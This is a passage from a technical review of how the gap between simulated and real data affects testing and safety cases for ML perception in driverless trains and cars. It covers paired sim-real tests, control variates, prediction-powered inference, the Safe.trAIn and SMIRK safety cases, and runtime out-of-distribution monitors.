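Some of the disagreement comes from treating variety and realism as single quantities. The effect of each factor depends on the objects, the network and everything else that varies. *The Power of Light* reviews two studies by the same lead author, Hinterstoisser, that randomised the colour of the light. Randomising the colour made little difference in one study but was among the most important factors in the other.

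Randomising several factors over wide ranges can leave few realistic images in the synthetic set. Suppose five independent factors, such as the camera height and the brightness of the sun, are spread evenly over some range in reality, and the developer randomises each over a range three times as wide. Only $(1/3)^5$ of the synthetic images, or one in 243, then have realistic values for all five, which is about 41 images in a set of 10,000. The density ratio for real images is 243, and under the theorem of Odunlami and colleagues this would make the limit on the excess error about 16 times as large as without the shift.

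If the developer measured the real ranges and made the simulated ones only 1.2 times as wide, 40% of the images would be realistic and the density ratio would be about 2.5. But if the measurements were wrong and the real camera fell outside the simulated range, the simulated data would not cover the real images. Narrower ranges therefore waste less data but require more accurate measurements. The calculation understates the value of variety, because a network can also learn from images outside the realistic range.

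Several recent studies combine randomisation with realism. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) trained robots to open doors in simulated scenes with randomised photorealistic materials and lighting. In unfamiliar scenes, the robots succeeded in 81% to 86% of attempts at each part of the task, compared with 5% to 20% when every object in training was plain grey. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) mixed randomised images with images that matched a description of the place where the detector would work. With 200 synthetic images, the mixture scored 0.739 on real images, compared with 0.697 for randomisation alone. For a railway, this would mean closely matching the real track geometry and camera while widely varying what the operator cannot predict, such as the shape of an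 obstacle.

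## Estimating real performance from synthetic tests and a few real ones

Even after reducing the reality gap, a developer has to estimate how well the system will perform on real inputs. Synthetic tests are plentiful but can give the wrong result, while there may be only a few hundred real tests. Statistical methods can combine the two. They greatly reduce the number of real tests needed to estimate average performance, but help much less with estimating the rate of rare failures.

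### False confidence and false alarms

Testing on synthetic data can hide the gap because the training and test data share the simulator's errors. In the earlier example of a train braking on wet leaves, the simulated train stops with 50 metres to spare and passes the test, but the real train cannot stop in time.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call this false confidence, meaning that the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. A false alarm is the reverse. For example, if a simulator renders low sun with too much glare, a detector may miss a person in the simulated image whom it would find in a real one. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence leaves a real fault in service. Developers can reduce either one by accepting more of the other. If the simulated train had to stop with 100 metres to spare, it would fail the braking test, as it should, but it would also fail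 many tests that the real train would pass.

To measure either error, a developer has to run the same tests in simulation and in reality. Few published studies report results this way. Of the 235 driving studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 compare simulation directly with reality. But only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight report how often the system passed or how often a driver had to take over. Of the 61 studies that use more than one category of metric, only three cover all four categories, from sensor data to safety outcomes.

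In their mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that a difference between simulation and reality matters for testing only if it changes the system's behaviour enough to change the test verdict. Each of these effects needs its own evidence. More realistic images may not change the behaviour at all, while a tiny timing error can reverse the verdict. Suppose a train needs 200 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and a person is 205 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.2 seconds before braking, the train stops one metre short, but with a delay of 0.3 seconds it hits the person. If the person were 300 metres ahead, the same timing error would make no difference. The researchers therefore recommend running paired simulated and physical tests, including cases close to the pass mark, and reporting both kinds of disagreement.

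### The same drives in simulation and on a track

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) shows how much simulated and real tests can disagree, in a small experiment with a 1:16-scale electric car, an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. Three neural networks steered the car from its camera images. The researchers tested each network with 19 effects that degraded the images, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths each, for a total of 285 tests. Each test consisted of one lap in simulation and one on the real track, and the car failed if it left the road.

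A severity score recorded whether the car recovered and how early in the lap it left the road. The score was the same in both settings in 58% of the tests, worse on the real track in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Of 86 tests that the simulated car passed, the real car failed 25, a false-confidence rate of 29%. In 21 of those 25, it never returned to the road. Based on the published counts, which differ slightly between tables, the real car passed about 18 of the roughly 200 tests that the simulated car failed, a false-alarm rate of 9%.

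The result reversed for adversarial attacks, which add to the image a pattern computed to make the network steer the wrong way. The simulated car completed 4 of 36 such tests and the real car completed 14. No attack had a worse outcome on the real track than in simulation, so 10 of the 32 simulated failures were false alarms. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images makes these attacks less effective. A simulator can therefore underestimate the risk from one hazard and overestimate it from another.

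The experiment also supports the argument about links. Under normal conditions, the distributions of steering angles in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars took different paths. A developer who compared only the networks' outputs would have wrongly concluded that the driving behaviour carried over.

The exact rates would not apply to another system. The researchers trained separate networks for simulation and for the real track, so some disagreements may come from the networks rather than the test setting. With only one lap per test, chance plays a part too. The rates also depend on which tests a developer chooses. With undegraded images, all six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road, so there were no disagreements.

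Simulation was still useful for choosing which real tests to run. For each test that the simulated car passed, the team measured how much the network's steering predictions varied when random parts of the network were switched off. If the team had repeated only the tests with above-median variation on the real track, it would have run 42 tests instead of 86 and still found 21 of the 25 failures. But in the four failures it would have missed, the car left the road and did not recover.

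### Agreement between simulators

Some researchers look for simulator errors by running the same test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a true defect only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This is a reasonable way to filter out false alarms, but it cannot detect real-world failures that occur in none of the simulators. For example, if none of them contains a cable trough, a track detector may pass in all three and still fail near a real one.

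*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) saves computing time by training a classifier to predict whether a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one will produce the same result. It runs the detailed simulator only when disagreement seems likely. In the same amount of time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. The study counted only failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator, and it does not show how many of them would occur in a real vehicle.

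### Whether synthetic tests reveal the same errors

A model may score equally well on real and synthetic images but make different mistakes on them. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*. They used a generator to create a new street scene from the label mask of each of 500 real Cityscapes images, so every real image had a synthetic partner with the same content and the same correct labels. The segmentation network they tested had been trained only on real images.

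The network's scores on the real and synthetic partners had a correlation of about 0.7 for cars and for pedestrians, which the team called surprisingly strong. For mIoU over all classes, the correlation was only 0.40, and it was 0.46 in a larger set of 15,000 images with masks from another model. The synthetic scores account for about half of the variation in the real ones ($r^2$) at a correlation of 0.7, but only 16% at 0.40.

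The errors also differed. The team computed 35 measurements for each region the network marked, such as its size and the network's uncertainty along its boundary. Simple rules based on these measurements could usually distinguish real inputs from synthetic ones, and they were more accurate on average when applied only to regions that were completely wrong. A developer who used the synthetic images to look for weaknesses would therefore find some real weaknesses, miss others and see some that do not exist. The result could be worse for a model trained on synthetic data, since it may do well on the synthetic test for the wrong reasons.

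### What a few real tests can show

Real tests avoid the simulator's errors, but a small number of them reveals little about rare failures. If a system fails each test with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

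Passing 300 tests without a failure supports a failure rate of at most 1%, because a system with a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once. Supporting a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A detector that fails on average once in 1,000 tests has a 74% chance of passing all 300. One failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

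The rule assumes that the tests are independent and drawn at random from the conditions of use. Three hundred consecutive video frames of one person on the track are closer to a single test than to 300. The 42 model-car tests chosen for their high uncertainty would not qualify either. They were meant to be harder than average, which makes them useful for finding failures but not for estimating how often failures occur. The bound also applies only to the tested version of the system, so a developer who retrains it and wants the same guarantee has to start counting again.

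Real testing alone becomes impractical when failure rates are very low. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show a fatality rate comparable to human drivers'.

### Control variates

Paired tests can make each real test more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a standard statistical method called control variates. A developer runs $n$ scenarios both in reality and in simulation, which gives real scores $F_i$ and simulated scores $G_i$. The developer then simulates $k$ further scenarios, with scores $G'_j$, and estimates the average real score as

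$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i+\beta\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\right)$$

The bracket corrects for luck in the choice of real tests. Suppose the track detector has an average IoU of 0.80 on 100 labelled recordings and 0.90 on simulated copies of them. On simulated copies of 10,000 other recordings, it averages 0.86. The 100 recordings were apparently easier than usual by 0.04, so with $\beta=1$ the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.76. The simulated scores are 0.10 too high, but a constant error cancels out of the bracket, so the simulator only has to reflect which scenarios are harder.

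The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated scores. When $k$ is very large, the average of the $G'_j$ hardly varies, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac1n\left(\sigma_F^2-2\beta\,\sigma_{FG}+\beta^2\sigma_G^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ and $\sigma_G^2$ are the variances of the real and simulated scores and $\sigma_{FG}$ is their covariance. This is smallest when $\beta=\sigma_{FG}/\sigma_G^2$. Substituting that value, with $\rho=\sigma_{FG}/(\sigma_F\sigma_G)$, gives

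$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_F^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\right)$$

The real tests alone would give a variance of $\sigma_F^2/n$. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance to $1-0.9^2$, or 19%, of that value.

| Correlation | Remaining variance | Real tests needed to match 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84% | 119 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5,025 |

When the number of simulations is limited, Luo and colleagues replace $\rho^2$ with $\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2$. With five extra simulations per pair ($k = 5n$), a correlation of 0.9 leaves 32.5% of the variance, compared with 19% if simulations were unlimited.

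In their test on real driving, the team used 138 recorded drives through intersections, a simulated reconstruction of each, and 781 further simulations. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and using the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, close to the best case. Matching this precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. The correlation was probably so high because the simulator rebuilt the same scenes that the car had recorded, under the same driving policy.

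Simulation helped much less with a walking robot. The scores measured how closely the robot followed a commanded velocity. Over 200 pairs of simulated and real tests, the correlation between the scores was only 0.07, so simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by just 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real score from the simulated score and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance was only about 6% lower than with all 200 real tests and no simulation, because the 50 training pairs could no longer contribute to the estimate. They equate the improvement to 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training, since a 6% lower variance is worth only about 6% more tests.

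The method's main assumption is that all scenarios, paired and simulated, are drawn independently from the conditions of use. Otherwise the bracket does not average to zero. If 30% of the extra simulations contain fog but only 1% of real journeys do, the correction will make the real tests look easier than they were, and the estimate will be too low. The extra scenarios therefore have to be replays of real recordings or follow the same proportions as real journeys.

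Luo and colleagues also limit the method to average performance and leave the worst cases for later work. Both of their driving measures were distances, which vary from drive to drive. Failures are harder to estimate because nearly every test has the same result. Suppose a system fails in one in 1,000 scenarios in reality and at the same rate in simulation, and half of the failures occur in the same scenarios. Simulation and reality then agree in 99.9% of scenarios, but the correlation is only about 0.5 and the variance of the estimate falls by 25%.

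With 300 pairs, there is also a 74% chance that no real failure occurs. The real scores are then all identical, so their estimated variance is zero and a standard confidence interval shrinks to a single point at a failure rate of 0%. This interval overstates how certain the result is, and the safe conclusion is still the $3/n$ upper bound of 1%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes a developer has plenty of real recordings but few labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a second model to label the rest. Luo and colleagues describe it as similar to their own idea, with synthetic labels in place of simulated scores. Its simplest form is the same formula with $\beta=1$.

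For the track detector, a larger and slower network could draw masks for 10,000 unlabelled recordings. Suppose the detector's average IoU against these masks is 0.90, and annotators also label 200 recordings by hand. On those, the detector scores 0.91 against the larger network's masks and 0.86 against the human ones. The larger network's masks therefore overstate the detector's IoU by 0.05, and the corrected estimate is 0.85. Since every image is real, the estimate avoids the reality gap in appearance and content.

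The recordings labelled by hand have to be a random sample of all the recordings, and the human labels have to be right. If annotators labelled only the clearest recordings, the correction would be too small. The machine labels don't have to be accurate, but the estimate is more precise when they are. If the machine labels are poor enough, the estimate with $\beta=1$ can be less precise than one based on the 200 human labels alone, so it is better to estimate $\beta$ from the data.

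Rare failures can go undetected when the two models share a weakness. If neither the detector nor the larger network recognises a track under deep snow, they may produce the same wrong mask, and the detector will be scored as correct against the network's labels. Only the human labels can correct this, but if snow like that appears in one recording in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 human-labelled recordings contains it.

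### Reshaping the test set

A developer may have no labels at all from operation, and may not be allowed to store the images. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, propose adjusting the original labelled test set instead. While the system is in use, software records how often the activation of each chosen neuron falls into each of several ranges, or bins. It keeps only these counts. An optimisation program then removes as few images as possible from the test set until, for every neuron $i$ and bin $j$,

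$$\left|\,q_{ij}^{\text{op}}-q_{ij}^{\text{test}}\,\right|\leq\epsilon$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the share of images in that bin in operation or in the remaining test set. The developer then calculates the safety score again on the images that are left. The program has to consider all the neurons together, because removing an image that improves the match for one neuron can worsen it for another.

In effect, this is importance weighting in which every weight is either 0 or 1. For example, a test set might have 7,000 clear and 3,000 foggy images, while only 1% of images from the railway line are foggy. If the activations reflect the fog well, the program would keep all the clear images and about 71 foggy ones. With the error rates from the earlier fog example, the estimated error falls from 2.2% to 1.04%, as it did with weighting.

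The only work so far is a feasibility study on handwritten digits. The team made a test set with too many 7s, 8s and 9s, then reshaped it to match the activations of 20 neurons to those from 5,300 "operational" images with fewer of these digits. In most runs, the class frequencies of the test set moved closer to those of the operational images. This is encouraging, but changing how often each digit occurs is label shift, not the covariate shift named in the study's title. The team also did not check whether the reshaped set gave a better estimate of any safety score.

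The method assumes that the chosen neurons reflect every relevant change in the inputs, and that the correct label for a given input stays the same. It also compares neurons one at a time, so it can miss changes in how neurons activate together. If the test images are synthetic, the reality gap may change the activations so much that no subset of the test set matches the real data.

Even a successful match can leave out rare conditions. The study used a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.01. If low sun outside a tunnel affects one image in 1,000, the reshaped test set could contain no such image and still match within that tolerance. The program can only remove images, so it cannot add a cable trough that was never in the test set.

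Another way to estimate accuracy without labels is to use the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated classifier has an average confidence of 95% on new images, about 95% of its answers should be right. *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* warns that confidence scores may become unreliable for inputs far from the training data. Its method therefore checks each input's distance from that data and flags those too far away. This improves the estimates, but a railway operator may most need to know the error rate for unfamiliar objects.

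### Staged tests of rare situations

When a dangerous situation is rare, random real tests are inefficient for studying it. If a person is on the track in one journey in 10,000, a sample of 300 journeys has a 3% chance of including at least one case. A developer can instead estimate the failure rate within that situation by staging it, such as with a dummy on a closed line. If the train detects the dummy in all 300 independent trials, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. Multiplying this by the frequency of one in 10,000 gives an upper bound of one in a million on the rate of journeys with a missed person. Random testing would need about three million journeys without a miss to support the same bound.

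The saving depends on two further assumptions, that the frequency is right and that the staged cases resemble the real ones in distance, lighting, clothing and posture. A dummy standing upright in daylight provides little evidence about a person lying between the rails at night. Simulation can help developers choose trials, as it did for the model car, by showing the distances and postures at which the detector performs poorly. If developers deliberately choose difficult cases, they have to weight the results by how often each case occurs before calculating an overall rate. This approach also works only for situations that someone has thought to stage.

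## How a safety case argues that the gap is harmless

A safety case has to give an independent assessor good reason to believe that the reality gap will not make the system dangerous. Schnitzer and colleagues developed such an argument for the track detector of the driverless regional train. They first compare the detector's scores on real and synthetic images, then its internal activations on both.

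### From a concern to a pass mark

The method starts with a list of AI safety concerns, which are properties of AI that can make a system unsafe, such as inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness. The train project identified 22 of them, according to the final report by Siemens Mobility, which builds the trains (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *Schlussbericht Safe.trAIn*). The developers then work through four steps.

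1. A team of AI specialists, railway experts and safety engineers selects the concerns that apply. "Problems with synthetic data", for example, applies only if the project uses synthetic data.
2. The team splits each concern into goals that are specific enough to measure.
3. It turns each goal into a verifiable requirement, a statement that the evidence can show to be true or false. For a measured quantity, this usually means setting a threshold.
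4. The developers take the measurements. If a requirement fails, they change the data or the model and measure again until it holds.

Fraunhofer IKS, which led the work on the train's safety case, drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to the narrower claims and evidence that support it. An assessor can use the diagram to trace a claim about the whole train down to a single measurement.

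For synthetic data, Schnitzer and colleagues set two goals. The model should perform about equally well on real and synthetic images, and it should process the two in a similar way. The corresponding requirements are

$$\big|\,PI(D_{real})-PI(D_{synth})\,\big|\leq\epsilon_{\text{score}}$$

$$\Delta\big(P_{\text{act}}^{\text{real}},\,P_{\text{act}}^{\text{synth}}\big)\leq\epsilon_{\text{act}}$$

Here $PI$ is a performance indicator (mIoU for the track detector). The second requirement limits the activation distance introduced earlier. The team fixes both thresholds in advance. With a score threshold of 0.03, a detector that scores 0.88 on synthetic images and 0.86 on real ones would meet the score requirement.

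Schnitzer and colleagues added the activation requirement because the score comparison depends heavily on the choice of images. If half the synthetic images show fog and all the real ones come from clear days, the detector might score 0.86 on both sets because the easier real images offset the loss from the reality gap. Its activations on the two sets would probably still differ. Schnitzer and colleagues reduce this risk by matching the content of the two sets, and they also want enough images for statistically significant results.

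Their example illustrates how to derive evidence. They do not claim that meeting both requirements shows that the gap is harmless, and they acknowledge that splitting a concern into goals can leave part of it out. The method also does not estimate the probability that the train will cause harm. It is best read as a template, and a project that adopts it has to defend several further assumptions.

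### Equal averages and rare failures

A detector's average scores on synthetic and real images can agree even if it fails on a small group of real images. Suppose it scores 0.90 on synthetic images and on 98% of real ones, but only 0.40 on the other 2%. Its real average is 0.89, and the difference of 0.01 would pass most thresholds. If it scored 0.91 on the 98%, both averages would round to 0.900 and comparing them would not reveal the failure.

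The score requirement also sets no minimum, so a detector that scores 0.40 on both data sets passes. A small measured difference may be due to chance. If the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 200 real images has a 95% margin of error of about 0.02, so a measured difference of 0.01 is compatible with a true difference of 0.03. A careful developer would therefore require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within the threshold. Finding no statistically significant difference is weaker evidence, because a small test set can easily miss a real difference.

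The best reply to these objections comes from another part of the same safety case. For the concern "lack of robustness", Schnitzer and colleagues require a minimum score in every condition $i$ that the ODD names:

$$PI(D_i)\geq v_i\quad\text{for all } i$$

The conditions include sensor noise, difficult lighting, bad weather, dirt or droplets on the lens, and partly hidden objects. Each minimum $v_i$ reflects how likely and serious the condition is. If the 2% of failures all occurred in fog, a minimum of 0.80 for fog would expose them. The National Academies likewise call for metrics tied to specific scenarios and tasks.

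This reply has two weaknesses. The first is that real images are scarce for many of the conditions, so Schnitzer and colleagues propose making the test sets by altering real images, for instance by changing their brightness. The second is that the altered images are themselves synthetic, and the researchers note that someone has to justify using them too. This makes the argument partly circular, though the problem is smaller than with a fully simulated scene because most of each image is still real.

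The other weakness is that the minimum scores protect only against conditions on the list. Low sun and a wet lens may each be harmless alone but harmful together, and six types of condition already form 15 pairs. Schnitzer and colleagues accept that they can't show their list is complete, so they add a search for unknown weaknesses and set a separate minimum score on the images it finds.

### Whether the real images represent the railway

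The score comparison applies only to the kinds of scenes in the real data set. Dangerous situations are scarce in real data, so they are mostly missing from the comparison.

Matching the synthetic and real data sets can remove scenes that appear only in the synthetic set. If 5,000 synthetic images show a person on the track and no real image does, the developer has to leave out those 5,000 images to give both sets the same proportion of people. The remaining images may show convincingly that the detector treats an empty simulated track like an empty real one, but they provide no direct evidence about a track partly hidden by a person.

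Fraunhofer IKS developed a taxonomy of railway operating conditions in the project. A developer can at least find out where evidence is missing by counting the real images for each entry. If there are none for "snow at night", meeting the score requirement is no evidence about snow at night, however small the overall difference is.

Staged scenes with a dummy can fill some of the gaps if the developer builds a simulated copy of each scene and checks whether the detector succeeds or fails on each version. Comparing scenes one by one, as Cheng and colleagues do with street images, prevents good results on some scenes from cancelling out bad results on others.

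The developer then has to extend the conclusion to scenes that exist only in simulation. Cheng and colleagues call it a crucial assumption of their method that what holds for the paired images also holds for new scenarios without a real counterpart. This is reasonable if the new scene only moves the dummy ten metres, but much less so if it adds snow when all the pairs were recorded in summer. The developer can test the assumption by setting aside all pairs of one kind, such as those recorded at night, and checking whether conclusions drawn from the other pairs hold for them. This still gives no direct evidence about a scene that nobody can stage.

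### Where the thresholds come from

Both requirements depend on chosen numbers. Schnitzer and colleagues say that no general rule exists for choosing them and leave the choice to a team with expertise in AI, safety and railways. They also warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. The follow-up paper by Zeller and Schnitzer still relies on expert judgement to choose the numbers.

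A threshold is easier to defend if it follows from a safety target for the whole system. The train project derived such a target for detecting obstacles. Its analyses found that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so the safety experts set a limit on the probability that the system fails when an obstacle is present. Using event trees, which trace how an initial event can lead to different outcomes, they arrived at a limit of 1%. Meller and colleagues equate this with safety integrity level 2, on a scale from 1 to 4 that engineers use for safety functions, and write

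$$\text{probability of failure on demand}=1-\text{recall}$$

The obstacle detector therefore needs a recall of at least 99%. At 99%, the detector on a train that met one dangerous obstacle a year would miss one per century on average, and the detectors across a fleet of 500 such trains would miss five a year.

With this target, a developer can calculate how large a reality gap is acceptable. If the detector finds 99.6% of people in synthetic tests, its recall can be at most 0.6 percentage points lower on real images. In a test with 500 real people, that is three more people missed. The threshold has a clear justification, but checking it takes far more real examples than most projects have.

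The calculation also depends on whether misses are counted per image or per encounter. A train approaching a person may record 200 images. If the detector misses the person in 1% of them at random, the misses hardly matter, because the next image shows the person again. If it instead misses one person in 100 throughout the approach, recall per image is still 99%, but the train may hit that person. The 1% limit therefore has to apply to whole encounters. Even then it is an average, so a detector could meet it while missing everyone who is lying down, if they make up less than 1% of encounters.

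There is no such simple link for the track detector. A drop of 0.02 in mIoU could mean slightly blurred edges everywhere or a missing track in a few images. Deriving a threshold would require simulating or testing how errors in the mask affect the decision to brake. Until then, experts have to judge how large a drop is acceptable.

Expert judgement is a normal part of safety engineering and doesn't make the argument worthless. An assessor can ask the team to record its reasons, to fix the threshold before seeing the results, and to show whether a slightly stricter threshold would change the conclusion. If the detector passes at 0.03 but fails at 0.025, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

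### What an activation test can detect

The activation requirement may have the opposite problem from the score requirement and be too hard to meet. The domain classifier of Odunlami and colleagues separated even photorealistic synthetic images from real ones almost perfectly. If the track detector's early layers preserve the differences that the classifier used, a sensitive test will separate the activations too. The measured distance will then be close to its maximum for any simulator, so none will meet the requirement, even if the differences never affect a mask.

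A coarser test, such as comparing the average activation of each neuron, is easier to pass but can miss dangerous differences. Even an exact comparison can miss rare failures. Total variation, a common distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If 98% of real images produce the same activations as synthetic ones and 2% produce completely different ones, the total variation distance is only 0.02. An activation test can therefore overlook the same 2% of images that the average score hides, so the two requirements are less independent than they appear.

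Similar activations do not guarantee correct answers either. If the simulator and the annotators label hidden rails differently, the detector can process synthetic and real images identically and still produce masks that are wrong by the annotators' standard. Comparing scores may catch this error, so comparing both scores and activations makes sense.

One argument for the activation requirement is that the test only has to detect differences that affect the model's answer. A developer can compare activations in later layers, which are closer to the output, and use known cases to choose the threshold. Suppose replacing the camera changes the activations by 0.10 without lowering the score, while snow changes them by 0.30 and lowers the score badly. A threshold of 0.20 would separate the two cases. If the harmless change produced the larger distance, no threshold would work, and the developer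 would have to choose another layer or distance measure.

This calibration needs labelled real images of both harmless and harmful changes, and the result may not carry over to other changes. Activations are probably more useful for finding individual real images that differ strongly from all the synthetic ones. Annotators can label these images first, which would also help with the rare failures that both averages miss.

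### A complete safety case inside a simulator

The train project wrote only an example safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine-learning component of a simpler system. SMIRK is an emergency brake for cars that reacts to pedestrians and exists only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The team followed AMLAS, a University of York framework with six stages, from defining the scope to deploying the model, and 34 pieces of documentation.

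Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the ODD minimal. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the simulated radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks that the situation is physically plausible. The car brakes only if both checks pass.

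The team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 images of human figures and shapes, none of which were used in training. The complete component met every requirement. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 driving tests with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away.

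These results do not show how SMIRK would perform on a real road, because the source and target domains are the same simulator. The safety case therefore does not have to address a reality gap. Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle, and that they have not systematically analysed which parts of the safety case would apply to one. They expect the requirements to carry over, and the work on data and deployment to change most.

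Simulated training data contains only what developers add to the simulator, so SMIRK's network saw very few things that were not pedestrians. A real country road has signposts, animals and bushes, any of which might trigger the brake. SMIRK's low rate of false detections was measured mostly against pedestrians and a few simple shapes, so it is weak evidence of how the system would respond to those objects. The radar was simplified too, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes.

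SMIRK's thresholds also have a weaker basis than the train's 1% limit. The requirement to recognise 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres takes its number from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a calculation of acceptable risk. The team's own tests showed that the component reached this level of performance.

SMIRK shows that a team can write and publish a full safety argument for a neural network, with every claim open to inspection. It also shows how much work that takes. Zeller and Schnitzer note that the argument is huge even though the operational design domain is very restricted, and that it is still unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough.

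### Monitoring the system in service

A developer can also accept that some harmful differences will remain and try to detect them in service. A runtime monitor checks the inputs or the model's behaviour while the train is moving. If the monitor detects something unfamiliar, the train can slow down, stop or signal a remote operator for help.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor and applies them to a system that detects runways during landing. On a train, an ODD monitor might measure visibility and raise an alarm when fog exceeds the specified limit. An out-of-distribution monitor compares each image with the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for unusual behaviour in the model itself, such as predicting a track in disconnected pieces.

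Monitors also have to detect both sudden and gradual changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot. On a railway, mud can cover a lens in a second. Vegetation beside the track changes over months, so there may be no single image unusual enough to raise an alarm.

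In the earlier worked example, with 1% error on covered inputs and 3% of inputs uncovered, the real error could be as high as 3.97%. If a monitor flags 90% of the uncovered inputs and the train responds safely each time, the upper limit falls to

$$0.97\times 0.01+0.03\times 0.10=1.27\%$$

The developer no longer has to know how the detector behaves on most unfamiliar inputs. However, the developer now needs evidence for the 90% figure and can measure it only on unfamiliar inputs that someone has thought to collect.

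A monitor may also share the detector's blind spots. The National Academies point out that a system can recognise a new object as new only if its learned features represent the object differently from familiar ones. A cable trough, for example, may produce the same features as a rail. The detector then marks it as track, and a monitor that uses those features detects nothing unusual.

### Monitors calibrated on synthetic data

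A monitor that learned from synthetic images may treat every real image as unfamiliar. Suppose it scores each image for unfamiliarity, and the scores of synthetic images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer sets the alarm threshold at 2.33, so that 1% of synthetic images exceed it. The scores of ordinary real images have the same spread but a mean of 2, because their texture and noise are different. Real images with an unfamiliar object have a mean score of 3.5. The table shows the share of images that the monitor flags in this invented case.

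| Alarm threshold | Synthetic images | Ordinary real images | Real images with an unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 88% |
| 4.33 | under 0.01% | 1% | 20% |

With the original threshold, false alarms would constantly stop the train. Raising the threshold to 4.33 reduces false alarms to 1%, but the monitor then misses four out of five unfamiliar objects, because the reality gap takes up most of the range in which the monitor could have recognised them.

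*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a similar effect for recorded speech. Its monitor flags a recording if its distance from the training recordings exceeds the 95th percentile of distances within the training set. Many recordings from new data sets exceed this threshold. According to the paper, this caution suits forensic work, where a wrong answer is worse than an extra review. It is less practical on a train. If the train's camera records ten images a second and the monitor flags 5% of ordinary ones, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average.

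Developers could instead train the monitor on unlabelled real recordings, which are fairly easy to collect. But the monitor would then learn to treat objects in those recordings as familiar, even if they were missing from the detector's simulated training data, as cable troughs were. A better compromise is to measure familiarity in the detector's own features and set the threshold on labelled real images, including some that the detector gets right and some that it gets wrong.

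SMIRK shows that a monitor can reject ordinary inputs even without a reality gap. Its second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image differs from the training data, and the system then ignores the detected object. The team added this monitor to prevent braking for objects that are not pedestrians. They tested it first on internal test data and then on the verification data that the independent engineers used.

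| | Internal test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m, without monitor | 444 | 330 |
| False detections within 80 m, with monitor | 13 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, without monitor | 173 | 165 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, with monitor | 193 | about 2,900 |

The counts are numbers of images, and the paper gives the last one as both 2,927 and 2,972. On the internal test data, the monitor removed nearly all false detections but added 20 misses. On the verification data, it made misses about 18 times as common. The component still passed, because its 3.2% miss rate was below the 7% limit.

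Nearly all the additional misses involved one figure, a construction worker who was the only adult man in the verification data. With the monitor, the system missed him in 2,600 of about 67,600 images, up from 54 without it. The training data contained a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes. The monitor probably treated the worker's clothing as unlike the training data, even though the ODD included road workers. All four driving tests with this figure ended without a collision, so they did not reveal the problem.

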